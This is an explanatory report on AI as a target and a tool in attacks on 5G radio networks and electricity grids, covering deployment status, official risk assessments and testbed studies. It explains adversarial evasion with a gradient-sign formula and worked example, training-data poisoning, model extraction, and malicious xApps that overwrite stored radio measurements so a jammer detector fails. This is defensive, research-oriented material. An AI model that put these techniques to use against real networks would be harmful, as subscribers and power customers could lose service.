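# Attacks on 5G networks and electricity grids that use or target AI: the risk model and the evidence

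## How 5G networks and electricity grids work, and where they use machine learning

A 5G network carries calls and data by radio between phones and the internet. An electricity grid carries power from generators to homes and factories. Operators of both have begun to use machine learning, software that derives its rules from data instead of having engineers write them, for some forecasting, classification and control. Attackers increasingly use AI to break into the computers that run industrial systems.

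AI can therefore be either a target or a tool in attacks on these networks. It is a target when an attacker makes a network's own learned model give wrong outputs, for instance by feeding it false measurements, and a tool when an attacker uses an AI model to plan an attack, write code for it or act on a compromised system. The evidence for both kinds of attack varies widely in strength, from real incidents to testbed experiments (which use real equipment or protocol software in a laboratory), simulations and argument alone. When AI is the target, whether anyone runs the model matters as much as the strength of the evidence, because an attack on a model that nobody runs is not yet a risk, however well researchers have demonstrated it.

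### The parts of a 5G network

Phones and other devices connect by radio to the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas on masts and rooftops and the computers that process their signals. The RAN connects to the core, a set of programs in data centres that checks each subscriber's identity, tracks where the phone is and routes its traffic.

The RAN makes most of the fast decisions. Spectrum is scarce, and many phones share the same band within each cell, the area one set of antennas covers. Every millisecond or less, the site's software decides which phone may use which piece of the band and how densely to pack data into the signal. Over longer intervals, it hands moving phones to neighbouring cells, adjusts antenna beams and switches off equipment in quiet hours.

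For most of the history of mobile telephony, operators bought all this as one closed product from one vendor. In February 2018 AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN ALLIANCE, whose specifications (O-RAN for short) split the base station into parts that different vendors can supply. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the split. A radio unit handles the radio-frequency signal and the lowest layer of signal processing. A distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing and the millisecond scheduling. A central unit manages each phone's connection and links the site to the core.

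The specifications also add the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a software platform on which the operator can install applications from independent developers. Its near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which receive measurements from the distributed and central units and send commands back within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Its non-real-time controller hosts rApps, which handle anything slower, typically at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). rApps analyse trends across many cells, train models and pass policies down to the xApps. Decisions that cannot wait 10 milliseconds stay inside the distributed unit, where researchers have proposed running a further class of application, the dApp, according to *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

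Traffic steering is the choice of which cell should serve which phone. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) models it with one rApp and five xApps. The rApp analyses long-term performance and writes a policy. One xApp collects current measurements from the radio nodes and stores them. Another uses them to predict the data rate a phone would get from its present cell and from each neighbouring cell. A third detects phones that behave abnormally. The fourth, the steering xApp, uses the policy, predictions and alerts to pick a cell, then triggers a fifth xApp to send the handover command. No person reviews the individual decisions, so an error in the predicted data rate can directly affect a handover.

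The xApps in this chain exchange much of their information through a common database. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how xApps can use a shared data layer to read, write and modify stored measurements such as throughput and signal quality. An xApp with those permissions can change the measurements that another vendor's model relies on, and researchers have built testbed attacks that use this access.

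The 5G core has a standard function for running learned models, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, adopted it in 2017. The NWDAF collects data from other core functions and returns statistics and predictions to them, for example about future load or devices with unusual traffic. The standard gives operators a common way to run such models, but it does not establish that any particular operator does.

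### What 5G operators actually run

O-RAN has reached commercial scale in a few places. Japan's Rakuten Mobile serves 10.2 million subscribers over 350,000 open, multi-vendor cells, and Deutsche Telekom is on course for 3,000 O-RAN sites in Germany by 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's report from the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own summit, *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress* (2026). But open RAN ranked near the bottom of network investment priorities in a survey by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade association, cited in TelecomLead's *Open RAN in 2026*. The ALLIANCE itself acknowledges, in *Multiple operators are getting their hands dirty deploying O-RAN based networks*, that adoption has taken longer than many expected.

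Operators can buy the open hardware without running learned applications on it, and the two controllers differ sharply in how far such applications have been deployed. AT&T put a third-party rApp on its live network in July 2025. In the autumn of 2026 Verizon and Ericsson announced a nationwide rollout of Ericsson's controller and reported that an rApp which reshapes antenna coverage had raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9% in the field. That is a best-case figure from the companies that sell and operate the system. In *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*, van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026) surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026 for the consultancy Analysys Mason. They found 58% at "partial autonomy", the second level on the industry's scale of network automation, and an expectation that rApp-based automation would more than triple in two years.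 Ericsson commissioned the survey. Not every rApp contains a learned model, and many combine AI with fixed rules. In TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that only a small number of the many suppliers who claim to offer rApps have shown them working in production.

xApps are at an earlier stage. Chih-Lin I and colleagues place the controllers that host them in operator laboratories and research testbeds. Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*, ran a network-state classifier inside an xApp on a live testbed, and gave as their reason that few earlier works had measured a model inside the controller's loop at all. Developers of learned xApps have to write the control logic, encode messages for each vendor's radio equipment, and collect and validate training data, a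 burden that *xDevSM* (2026) blames for the slow arrival of such control in real deployments. *The xApp Store* (2025) does mark two open-source controller platforms as having industrial deployments, but a deployed platform is no proof of a learned xApp on it. The same work found that many existing xApps skip the controller's own messaging system and talk to the radio interface directly, for speed, which makes them harder to vet before installation.

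Learned models also run inside vendors' base-station software, outside both controllers. The most advanced case is a scheduler with link adaptation, in which a neural network predicts radio conditions and the software chooses how much data to pack into each transmission. Ericsson has moved it into large-scale commercial trials on T-Mobile's live US traffic and claims that it uses spectrum nearly 10% more efficiently than the rule-based method (Ericsson, 2026). Bahrain's Batelco plans to trial the same product.

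Against that background the status of each job looks as follows.

Interference classification means deciding, from signal measurements or an image of the spectrum, whether a jammer or another unwanted signal is present. Chiejina and colleagues built an xApp that does this on their own testbed, and nothing in the general evidence on xApps suggests that this one is in commercial use.

Traffic steering has gone further. Verizon and Ericsson demonstrated it in a live environment on the slower controller, and the national rollout will include the platform for it. Most researchers study a different form, in which xApps steer individual phones within a second, and that form has no comparable record outside test networks.

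A modern 5G antenna has dozens or hundreds of small elements, and the site concentrates its energy into beams by coordinating their signals. Beam selection covers both slow adjustment of the overall coverage pattern, which Verizon runs commercially in the rApp described above, and fast beamforming for individual phones, which is still in trials. Nokia is adding AI to beamforming, scheduling and the estimation of radio conditions on graphics processors, and lists eight further operators with proofs of concept or live trials (Nokia, 2026). Orange was preparing a live-network test in September 2026 (Blackman, 2026, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*), and BT plans one for 2027. In Helsinki, the operator Elisa ran voice, mobile data and video analytics on the same platform in its live network. This shows that radio and AI workloads can share a computer, but it is unclear whether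 a learned model formed any beams.

Anomaly detection, the search for cells or devices that depart from their normal pattern, is probably in commercial use, but the evidence is general. The ALLIANCE wrote in *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments* (2026) that operators already apply AI to it, without naming them. In November 2026, Verizon, one of the most advanced operators, still had its anomaly-detection rApp on the list of applications to test and deploy, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026).

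Telecom companies are also testing language models. Vivo Brazil is testing an Ericsson service that turns plain-language requests into network instructions, and Aira Technologies (2026) reports that an rApp written by generative AI ran in a test environment modelled on AT&T's network. In the Analysys Mason survey, 94% of operators planned to have AI agents coordinate several rApps within two years, though such plans often slip.

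### The parts of an electricity grid

Power stations, wind farms and solar parks generate electricity. Transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines take it to customers at lower voltages. Substations between these levels contain transformers, which change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which can disconnect a line. A grid operator's staff monitor the whole system from a control room and decide which generators run and which lines carry the load.

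The control room monitors and controls grid equipment through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) describes its main parts. Remote terminal units collect sensor readings, convert them to digital form and send them to the control room, and they carry out the commands it sends back. Phasor measurement units report voltage, current and frequency at much higher resolution, and smart meters do a similar job at the customer's end. A calculation called state estimation reconciles the network measurements into a single estimate of the grid's condition.

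Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that control machinery on site. A PLC reads a sensor, compares the reading with a setting, and opens a valve or trips a breaker. Engineers call such equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office IT. An intruder in the office network can read email and steal files, but one who reaches the OT can move physical equipment. In 2015 attackers got into the information systems of Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and caused significant power cuts.

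What makes a grid fragile is that it stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation must match consumption, plus losses, at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current registers any mismatch. If generation falls short, the spinning generators give up some of their stored energy and slow down, and the frequency drops with them. To a first approximation the initial rate is

df/dt = f₀ × (P_gen − P_load) / (2 × H × S)

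where f₀ is the normal frequency, P_gen and P_load are generation and consumption, S is the combined rating of the running generators, and H is their inertia, the number of seconds for which their stored rotational energy could supply full output. Take a 50 Hz grid with 30,000 megavolt-amperes of generators running and an inertia of 5 seconds. The sudden loss of a 1,000 megawatt plant gives 50 × (−1,000) / (2 × 5 × 30,000), or a fall of about 0.17 Hz every second. If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in six seconds, around the level at which European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. In practice reserve plants and batteries respond within seconds, and the operator has arranged them beforehand on the strength of a forecast. Wind and solar make the forecast harder, since their output depends on the weather.

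Voltage also needs balancing, but locally. It drops along a heavily loaded line and rises where rooftop solar panels feed power back in. Operators correct it with adjustable transformers, banks of capacitors and the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

### What grid operators run

There is less evidence about deployment for electricity grids than for 5G. Telecoms vendors announce each customer trial, whereas reviews of AI for grids describe methods more than installations. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, a large Chinese grid company. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, they state that they do not rank methods by how mature their deployment is.

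Forecasting is the best-supported example of routine machine learning use in electricity grids. Meng and colleagues call AI "widely used" for specific power-system tasks, naming forecasts of demand and renewable output first, then estimating operating states and identifying faults. *From Transformers to Large Language Models* (Antonesi, Cioara and colleagues, 2025) adds that traditional machine learning had already delivered results in demand forecasting. It reviews 99 papers, narrowed from 8,550 search results, on energy uses of the transformer, the newer design on which language models are also based. Those papers show that researchers have adapted transformers to load, wind and solar forecasting, often with good accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that control rooms have replaced their older models. Attacks on machine-learning forecasting therefore have real targets, though attacks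 on one particular transformer design may not.

Learned attack detectors look for signs of intrusion in network traffic or for falsified values in the grid's measurements. Zibaeirad and colleagues survey many such detectors and describe a research field with unsolved problems, including the risk that an attacker misleads the detector. Utilities may well run commercial monitoring products with learned components, but the evidence on detectors that inspect electrical measurements, the kind most attack papers study, comes only from research papers.

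The leading machine-learning method for voltage control is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Meng and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "explores" control strategies, and give the example of charging a battery within operating limits. Their language is much more cautious here than for forecasting. A controller that sets voltages on a live network would also need proof that it respects physical limits. Learned voltage control is best classed as a research method.

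Operator assistants are language models that answer questions about procedures, summarise alarms or draft a plan of action. Antonesi and colleagues see generative AI beginning to support day-to-day operations, but most of the language-model studies they collected concern buildings, chiefly the automation of energy simulations. Meng and colleagues, who are researchers at a grid company, recommend that an agent not make grid-operating decisions, because a fluent answer can violate the laws of circuits or overlook an equipment limit. Practice at other utilities may differ, but the recommendation fits a technology that is still in studies and early trials.

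### How an attacker misleads a learned model

Two kinds of attack recur in the research on both networks. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to a trained model's input so that its output is wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the model's training data so that it later gives wrong outputs for unaltered inputs.

A toy version of the interference classifier shows how little an evasion attack may need to change the input. The model takes four readings, each scaled to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 0.65 to get a score. It reports interference if the score is above zero. The weights and readings below are invented.

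| Reading | Weight | Honest value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data blocks that fail | +3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Throughput | −2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Rate of retransmission | +2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Signal quality | −3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The unaltered readings give 1.80 − 0.60 + 1.00 − 1.20 − 0.65 = 0.35, and the model correctly detects interference. The altered readings give 1.65 − 0.70 + 0.90 − 1.35 − 0.65 = −0.15, and it detects none. The attacker changed each reading by only 0.05, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, so together the four changes lower the score by 0.05 × (3 + 2 + 2 + 3) = 0.50. Random errors of the same size would rarely flip the decision, because only the attacker's combination does so out of the sixteen ways to move the four readings up or down by 0.05.

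If all weights are of similar size, the effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n because they partly cancel. One of the models that Chiejina and colleagues tested takes 60 inputs (four measurements over fifteen time windows), so a coordinated change would have about eight times the effect of random noise. Their other model reads a spectrum image of 128 by 128 points, or 16,384 inputs, and the ratio would be 128. These figures assume a linear model, so for a neural network they indicate only a tendency.

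A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the right directions, but it has a gradient, which measures how much the model's error changes when each input moves slightly. The standard recipe is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the unaltered input, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The method keeps only the signs of the gradient, and ε (epsilon) caps the change to any one input. For the toy classifier, with ε at 0.05, the formula gives the altered column in the table. Chiejina and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in their testbed attacks. Stronger methods take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

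Computing a gradient requires knowledge of the model's internals, called white-box access. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but this can be enough for an attack. If the toy model revealed its score, an attacker could submit the unaltered readings once, then change each reading slightly in turn, and learn the signs of all four weights from five queries. If it revealed only "interference" or "none", the attacker would need many more queries, or could collect enough input-output pairs to train a copy of the model. The attacker could then work out the changes on the copy and try them on the original, where they often work too. Dayaratne and colleagues list this copying, called model extraction, among the threats to the radio controller, since a malicious xApp that can read the shared database is well placed to collect the pairs.

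Poisoning would leave the four readings unaltered. Suppose an attacker adds records of real interference, labelled "none", to the training data, and the model learns to subtract 1.05 instead of 0.65. The same readings now score −0.05, and the model misses the jammer. Poisoning requires earlier access, either to the stored training data or to the sensors that supply it, and its effect lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data. The meaning of "poisoning" varies in the 5G literature. A threat table from the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group, which Chiejina and colleagues reproduce, uses the phrase "training or test data poisoning" and so includes changes to live inputs that most machine-learning researchers would call evasion.

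The arithmetic also assumes that the attacker can set every input, which is rarely possible in practice. An xApp with write permission can overwrite any stored measurement, but a transmitter outside the network can change only what the antennas receive, and its effect on each reading is hard to predict. On a grid, the laws of circuits relate the measurements to one another, so a false value at a single meter may be inconsistent with nearby readings.

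## The risk model: the steps from access to harm, and what official analyses say about them

The altered readings in the toy interference classifier cause harm only if an attacker can get them into the database, some equipment acts on the model's wrong answer, and nothing corrects the action in time. An intruder who bypasses the models and sends commands directly to a controller faces similar obstacles. Either attack has to go through five steps to cause harm.

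| Step | On a 5G network | On an electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A malicious xApp gets onto the radio controller | An intruder moves from the office network into the control network |
| Influence | The xApp overwrites measurements that a steering model reads | The intruder alters meter readings or sends commands to a controller |
| Wrong action | The steering application moves phones to a crowded cell | A breaker opens, or the control room schedules too little generation |
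| Missed safeguard | No alarm or limit on handovers stops it | Protection devices and staff fail to correct it |
| Harm | Calls drop and data slows | Customers lose power, or equipment breaks |

Separating the steps makes it easier to see what a given result covers. If researchers fool a steering model nine times out of ten, they have measured only the influence step. The evidence is often much weaker on how an attacker would get in and whether any phone would lose service. Harm also varies in size, and estimates of blackout losses are attempts to measure that.

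### Where AI enters the chain

*AI for Beyond 5G Networks* (Benzaïd and Taleb, 2022) divides the roles of AI in network security into defender, offender and victim. The offender role corresponds to attacks that use AI, and the victim role to attacks that target it.

Defenders use AI mostly at the safeguard step, to detect abnormal traffic, trace an alarm to its cause, or help decide when to rearrange network addresses and paths so that an intruder's knowledge of the network goes out of date. They can also use it at the access step, for example to check whether a device's radio signal has the distinctive physical features of the device it claims to be.

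As a tool, AI helps attackers mainly at the access step, where a model can map a network, rank its weak points and write code. It may also help later, because an intruder who has reached a grid's control network still has to work out which of many controllers matters, and a model could explain unfamiliar equipment. Benzaïd and Taleb expected malware that picks its own targets. Their example was DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration in which a neural network releases the harmful code only when it recognises the intended victim from signs such as location and user activity. They also predicted wide use of AI-driven attacks on 5G, but they based this on what the technology could do, not on actual incidents.

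Attacks that target AI involve the influence and wrong-action steps, and also the safeguard step if the safeguard is itself a learned model. Benzaïd and Taleb describe one such attack but did not build it. An operator uses an online machine-learning service to spot suspicious activity in its radio network. The attacker extracts a copy of the service's model and builds it into malware on many infected devices. The malware uses the copy to shape a flood of connection requests that the real detector will let through. The copied model is the attacker's tool, and the operator's detector is both the safeguard and the target.

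The difficulty of each step depends on the route. A malicious xApp gives an attacker far more control over a model's inputs than a transmitter near an antenna does, but someone has to install it. Dayaratne and colleagues argue that the xApp still takes fewer resources, because fake radio nodes and jammers first require money or a larger break-in. They compare it to harmful apps that get past the checks of phone app stores. This comparison probably makes access look too easy, because an operator can examine each of the few applications it installs, while a phone store handles a vast number of apps from strangers.

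### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for each step falls into one of four grades. *In the field* means a real incident on a working network, *on a testbed* means a test in a laboratory, and *in simulation* means that the network itself was a computer model. *By argument only* means reasoning from specifications or known weaknesses, including threat catalogues and experts' scores.

The evidence for one attack can have different grades at different steps, and the whole chain is only as well supported as its weakest step. The testbed attacks on the interference classifier started with a malicious xApp already in place, so they are testbed evidence for the influence step but not for how the xApp would get there.

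The grade also differs from the likelihood. An intrusion that happened once may never recur, and an attack shown only in simulation may turn out to be easy. A testbed can show only how likely one step is to succeed under laboratory conditions. Only records of real attacks can show how often intruders get in, and those records are incomplete because victims do not report every attack.

### Multiplying the chances

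The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real network. Suppose an attempted attack has a 0.1 chance of gaining access. If it succeeds, it has a 0.5 chance of influencing a model or controller. Given that influence, the chance of a wrong action is 0.3, and given a wrong action, the chance that every safeguard misses it is 0.1. If harm always follows from there, then

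P(harm) = P(access) × P(influence | access) × P(wrong action | access, influence) × P(missed | access, influence, wrong action)

= 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015

or 15 in 10,000 attempts. The vertical bar means "given". An AI tool that doubles only the chance of access gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003. The risk has doubled, though 997 attempts in 1,000 still fail. But the product describes a single attempt, and a tool may also make attempts cheaper. A hundred attempts at 0.0015 produce 0.15 harmful attacks on average. Three hundred at 0.003 produce 0.9.

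Each probability after the first must be conditional on the steps before it. A safeguard that misses one accidental fault in a thousand may miss a much larger share of the faults caused by someone who has studied it, so its record in ordinary operation does not give the last probability.

The error gets worse when one intruder holds several positions. Dayaratne and colleagues describe a hypothetical malicious xApp that can read and write the shared database and also send control commands to the radio nodes. It could falsify measurements, order a bad handover, and overwrite the data an anomaly detector would need to notice the attack. In its *5G Risk Analysis*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gives the broader example of a 5G network's management systems, which can reach and change every other part of the network.

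Now suppose that a fifth of successful intrusions are deep, meaning the intruder can alter data, commands and alarms. The rest are shallow, and the safeguards catch everything they cause. These figures are also invented.

| Intrusion | Share | Influence | Wrong action | Missed safeguard | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| Shallow | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
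| Average | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.063 |

The averages are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so an analyst who multiplied them by the 0.1 chance of access would still get 0.0015. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0063, more than four times as high. The correct conditional chances are 0.5 for influence, about 0.38 for a wrong action and about 0.33 for a missed safeguard. The last two are higher than the averages because the intruders who get that far are mostly the deep ones.

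The same table shows why the effect of an AI tool depends on whom it helps. If the tool doubled the number of intrusions but all the extra ones were shallow, the risk of harm would stay at 0.0063. If it instead raised the deep share from a fifth to two fifths without changing the number of intrusions, the risk would double to 0.0126. A measured rise in break-ins therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in blackouts or lost mobile service.

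### How the official analyses score risk

Official analyses use a simpler version of this model. *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines risk as the probability that a threat exploits a vulnerability, multiplied by the impact if it does. This probability combines most of the steps from access to harm into one number. No agency has the data to calculate that number, so analysts estimate it using different methods.

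The ETSI document reproduces a threat catalogue by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group. The group follows ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information-security risks. It lists what needs protection, the weaknesses and the threats, then rates each threat for severity and likelihood. The owner of a risk can reduce it, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it through insurance or outsourcing, or accept it. The document contains no binding requirements.

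The alliance revises the catalogue often and has expanded its coverage of machine learning. Later analysts took three dedicated machine-learning threats from the 2022 edition. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), a later edition than the one ETSI published, lists 37 in twelve groups. Some of that growth is overlap, since poisoned training data appears under at least four headings. Some entries come from the general literature on machine learning, including one on adversarial examples that mentions self-driving cars and healthcare as the critical applications. The entries on model outputs are more specific to the network. In one, an attacker makes a model's output incorrect or out of range, the radio equipment that uses it fails, and subscribers lose service. Another entry concerns inputs chosen to make a model compute for as long as possible. That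 could matter on a controller with a deadline of a second or less, where a late answer may be as useless as a wrong one. The catalogue supports all of these entries only by argument.

By February 2026 the catalogue had reached version 8.0. The O-RAN Alliance (2026) still planned to update its initial risk analysis to reflect protections it had since added to the specifications, so some of the analysis's ratings may be too high.

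Most government studies rely on expert scoring. The BSI's *Open-RAN Risk Analysis* (2022), carried out by the security firm Secunet, considers five protection goals, among them confidentiality and availability, from the viewpoints of the user, the operator and the state. It assesses a best case, in which an operator implements every optional protection in the specifications, and a worst case, in which it implements none. Telecoms Tech News translated the main finding as "medium to high security risks" from many of the interfaces and components. Because the study rates likelihood but not impact, this finding describes how exposed the parts are and gives little indication of how much service a successful attack would disrupt.

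In its newer series, the BSI uses a threat-modelling method called PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) and 21 example scenarios, such as a failure of emergency calls, to find which parts of a 5G network are critical. It found that every part is critical, and its overall analysis found the radio network especially important for regional availability. The BSI's *5G Risk Analysis* volume on the radio network (2025) assesses how likely such scenarios are if the radio network fails or is attacked.

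The NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity of Open Radio Access Networks* (2022) compares open and traditional networks. National authorities wrote it with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It takes the risks from an earlier joint assessment of 5G and judges whether Open RAN would leave each about the same, increase it or reduce it. ENISA contributed an analysis of how the O-RAN ALLIANCE develops its specifications, and European telecoms regulators surveyed operators about the market (ENISA, 2022). The analysis and survey provide evidence about procedures and commercial plans but do not measure attacks.

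All of these analyses concern mobile networks. For grids, the US Department of Energy published an assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure in April 2024. It sorted the risks into unintended failures, adversarial attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. Adversarial attacks treat AI as a target, hostile uses treat it as a tool, and a compromised supplier is one way to gain access. Unintended failures have no attacker but can still pass through the last three steps of the chain, so operators have reason to limit what a model may do even where they expect no attack. The assessment organises expert judgement and does not estimate how often any of these things happens.

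### What the scores mean for learned models

The fullest account of how experts reach such scores is the *Open RAN Security Report* (2023) from the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The analysts lacked the data for a quantitative assessment and wrote that their own was "bound to be subjective to an extent". They took the alliance's 2022 catalogue, removed 40 duplicates and kept 82 threats. They then split each threat by the component it affects and the type of damage, which produced 1,338 entries.

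Each component was rated low, medium or high on four scales. Two cover impact, which depends on how badly a breach affects one subscriber's session and how much of the network it reaches. The other two cover likelihood, which depends on how much an attacker would value the component and how many such components a typical network contains. Lookup tables combine each pair of ratings, and a final table combines the resulting impact and likelihood into a risk level.

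The analysts rated the effect on a subscriber as medium for both radio controllers, because the controllers mainly optimise the network and a breach should slow service without dropping sessions. The slower controller, which hosts rApps, reaches large parts of the network, so they rated its impact and the risk of a malicious rApp as high. The faster controller, which hosts xApps, covers a limited area, and they rated the risk of a malicious xApp as medium.

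The medium rating for subscribers is open to doubt, because a steering xApp can order a handover to a cell that cannot serve the phone. But a higher rating would not have changed the impact score, because the analysts' table gives a component with medium reach a medium impact whatever it does to subscribers. An attack that cut off every phone in one district would score the same as one that slowed them down. That scoring may suit an operator weighing risks across a whole country, but it suits a hospital in that district much less.

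The most quoted result is that only 4% of the threats are unique to Open RAN. That figure depends on how threats are counted, since a general threat such as insecure design is counted again for every component and type of damage. The report's appendix has 55 rows of unique threats, and all but two concern the controllers, their applications or the interfaces that serve them. Sixteen of the 55 concern machine learning directly: poisoned training data, altered models, and flaws that a model inherits from another model. The 4% therefore includes most of the threats that matter for AI as a target. The Quad analysts warned against dismissing it, because five of the ten components and interfaces they rated high-risk belong to this group.

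Percentages from a threat list are a poor measure of attacks. The Quad analysts put denial of service (attacks that make something unavailable) at 27% of their entries. According to *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, which combines threat modelling with practical experiments, 60% of the risks found as of 2024 concerned denial of service and performance. The second category is broader, but the gap also shows how much such percentages depend on what each analyst chooses to count.

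The Quad's analysts also ran laboratory tests, which makes their work stronger than an analysis based only on scores. They tested one interface, the open fronthaul, which links the radio unit on the mast to the distributed unit. They confirmed that an operator could address its risks by following the specification, and estimated that the same would hold for other interfaces because these use similar kinds of connection. They left tests of the cloud platform and of "intelligence", their term for the controllers and their models, for future study. Their conclusion that Open RAN can be as secure as a traditional network is therefore backed by a test of the fronthaul, but relies on judgement for the parts that run learned models. They also knew of no established best practice for protecting a model against poisoning.

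Three years later, the alliance's mandatory requirements include preventing data poisoning, training models on adversarial inputs, and protecting a model's integrity and confidentiality. A tester can check whether a model file has a valid signature, but it is much harder to show that training data contain no poison. Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2026) observe that assessments of software vulnerabilities in O-RAN often depend on manual, subjective work and give inconsistent results. This is a reason to treat a one-level difference between two official ratings as weak evidence.

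### Do open interfaces weaken or strengthen security?

The official texts differ in tone even where they share a source. The alliance's security group writes that the attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to get in, "expands considerably" compared with a traditional radio network. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in its summary of the *Open RAN Security Report*, expects it to grow "by a small degree".

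One argument that openness weakens security is that it adds suppliers and connections. ENISA lists immature specifications, a more complex environment, a greater risk of misconfiguration, and more entry points regardless of the supplier. An operator with one vendor can hold that company responsible for making the parts work together safely, but an operator with several has to do that work itself. According to the Quad's review of earlier studies, the French Institute of International Relations made a similar argument in 2022 and added that the alliance did not publish how it develops its specifications.

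However, outsiders can look for flaws in an open specification, which they cannot do with a vendor's private interface. An operator can also replace a weak component without replacing the whole radio network. RCR Wireless News reported that EU authorities saw Open RAN as a possible way to avoid depending on a single supplier once the technology matures. In 2021 the Japanese operator NTT Docomo predicted a level of security "far beyond anything existing today", but it was promoting its own Open RAN programme. The Quad analysts expected open specifications to break the oligopoly of base-station suppliers, and this policy aim may also have influenced their view of the risks.

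Part of the disagreement is about how secure traditional base stations are. Only the vendors can easily inspect them, so they may have few known flaws because few people have looked. The Quad analysts assumed that traditional sites use an unsecured link between the antenna equipment and the processing unit, and an encrypted open link is an improvement on that.

Encryption is an improvement only if the operator turns it on. The BSI's study criticised the fact that many protections were optional in 2022, and the alliance has since addressed much of that criticism. Its 2026 tables specify encryption and authentication for the interfaces of both controllers. On the fronthaul, however, the extra encryption layer for control, user and timing traffic is still optional. The Quad analysts noted that operators do not always enable optional features, sometimes because they slow the network down.

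The risk to learned models comes mostly from the applications an operator installs and the permissions it gives them, so the dispute over interfaces matters less for these models than it first appears. Encryption protects messages between components, but it does not stop a malicious xApp that has permission to write to the database. An operator that opens its interfaces without installing learned applications adds little of this risk. A traditional vendor's base station with a neural network in its scheduler has a model to attack even if every interface is closed, though both attackers and independent testers will find that model harder to study.

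## Malicious applications inside the 5G radio controller

Researchers testing attacks on AI in mobile networks have most often gone through the controller's shared database. A malicious application (xApp) alters measurements stored there, and an xApp that uses machine learning reads them and makes a wrong decision. Researchers have probably favoured this attack partly because a laboratory can run the controller's software on a single server, so the number of studies is a poor guide to where networks are most exposed. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which maps the published experiments, finds that most proposed defences protect the controller and its applications. Few researchers have studied the distributed unit, although it processes the live radio signal.

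### From a stored measurement to a wrong command

Chiejina and colleagues built a control loop around their jammer-detecting xApp. The base station records the last 10 milliseconds of the signal it receives and sends the recording to the controller. A program there turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency carried at each moment, and stores it in the shared database. The xApp fetches the newest spectrogram and classifies it as clean or jammed. A policy program then sets the base station to pack data as densely as it can if the signal is clean, and otherwise to use an adaptive mode that packs data less densely when errors rise.

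A malicious xApp has to overwrite the picture after the controller stores it and before the classifier reads it. The whole loop took 546 milliseconds in the laboratory: 272 to receive the recording, 133 to forward it, 97 to convert and store it, and 44 to run the model. A second version of the classifier replaced the picture with four performance measurements (signal quality, throughput, the share of data blocks that fail, and the coding scheme in use). Its loop took 56 milliseconds, so an attacker had far less time to compute a change.

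If the attacker succeeds, the classifier labels a jammed signal as clean. The base station then keeps packing data too densely for the signal to carry, so blocks fail and the phone's upload slows. The malicious xApp causes this damage only if someone is also jamming the channel or other strong interference is present.

### The interference classifier in 2023 and 2024

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe their *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* as the first demonstration of the attack. Their xApp used a standard image-recognition network, ResNet18, to sort pictures of radio signals by type of interference. The attacker had white-box access and altered the stored pictures with either the single-step gradient method or a version with 20 smaller steps.

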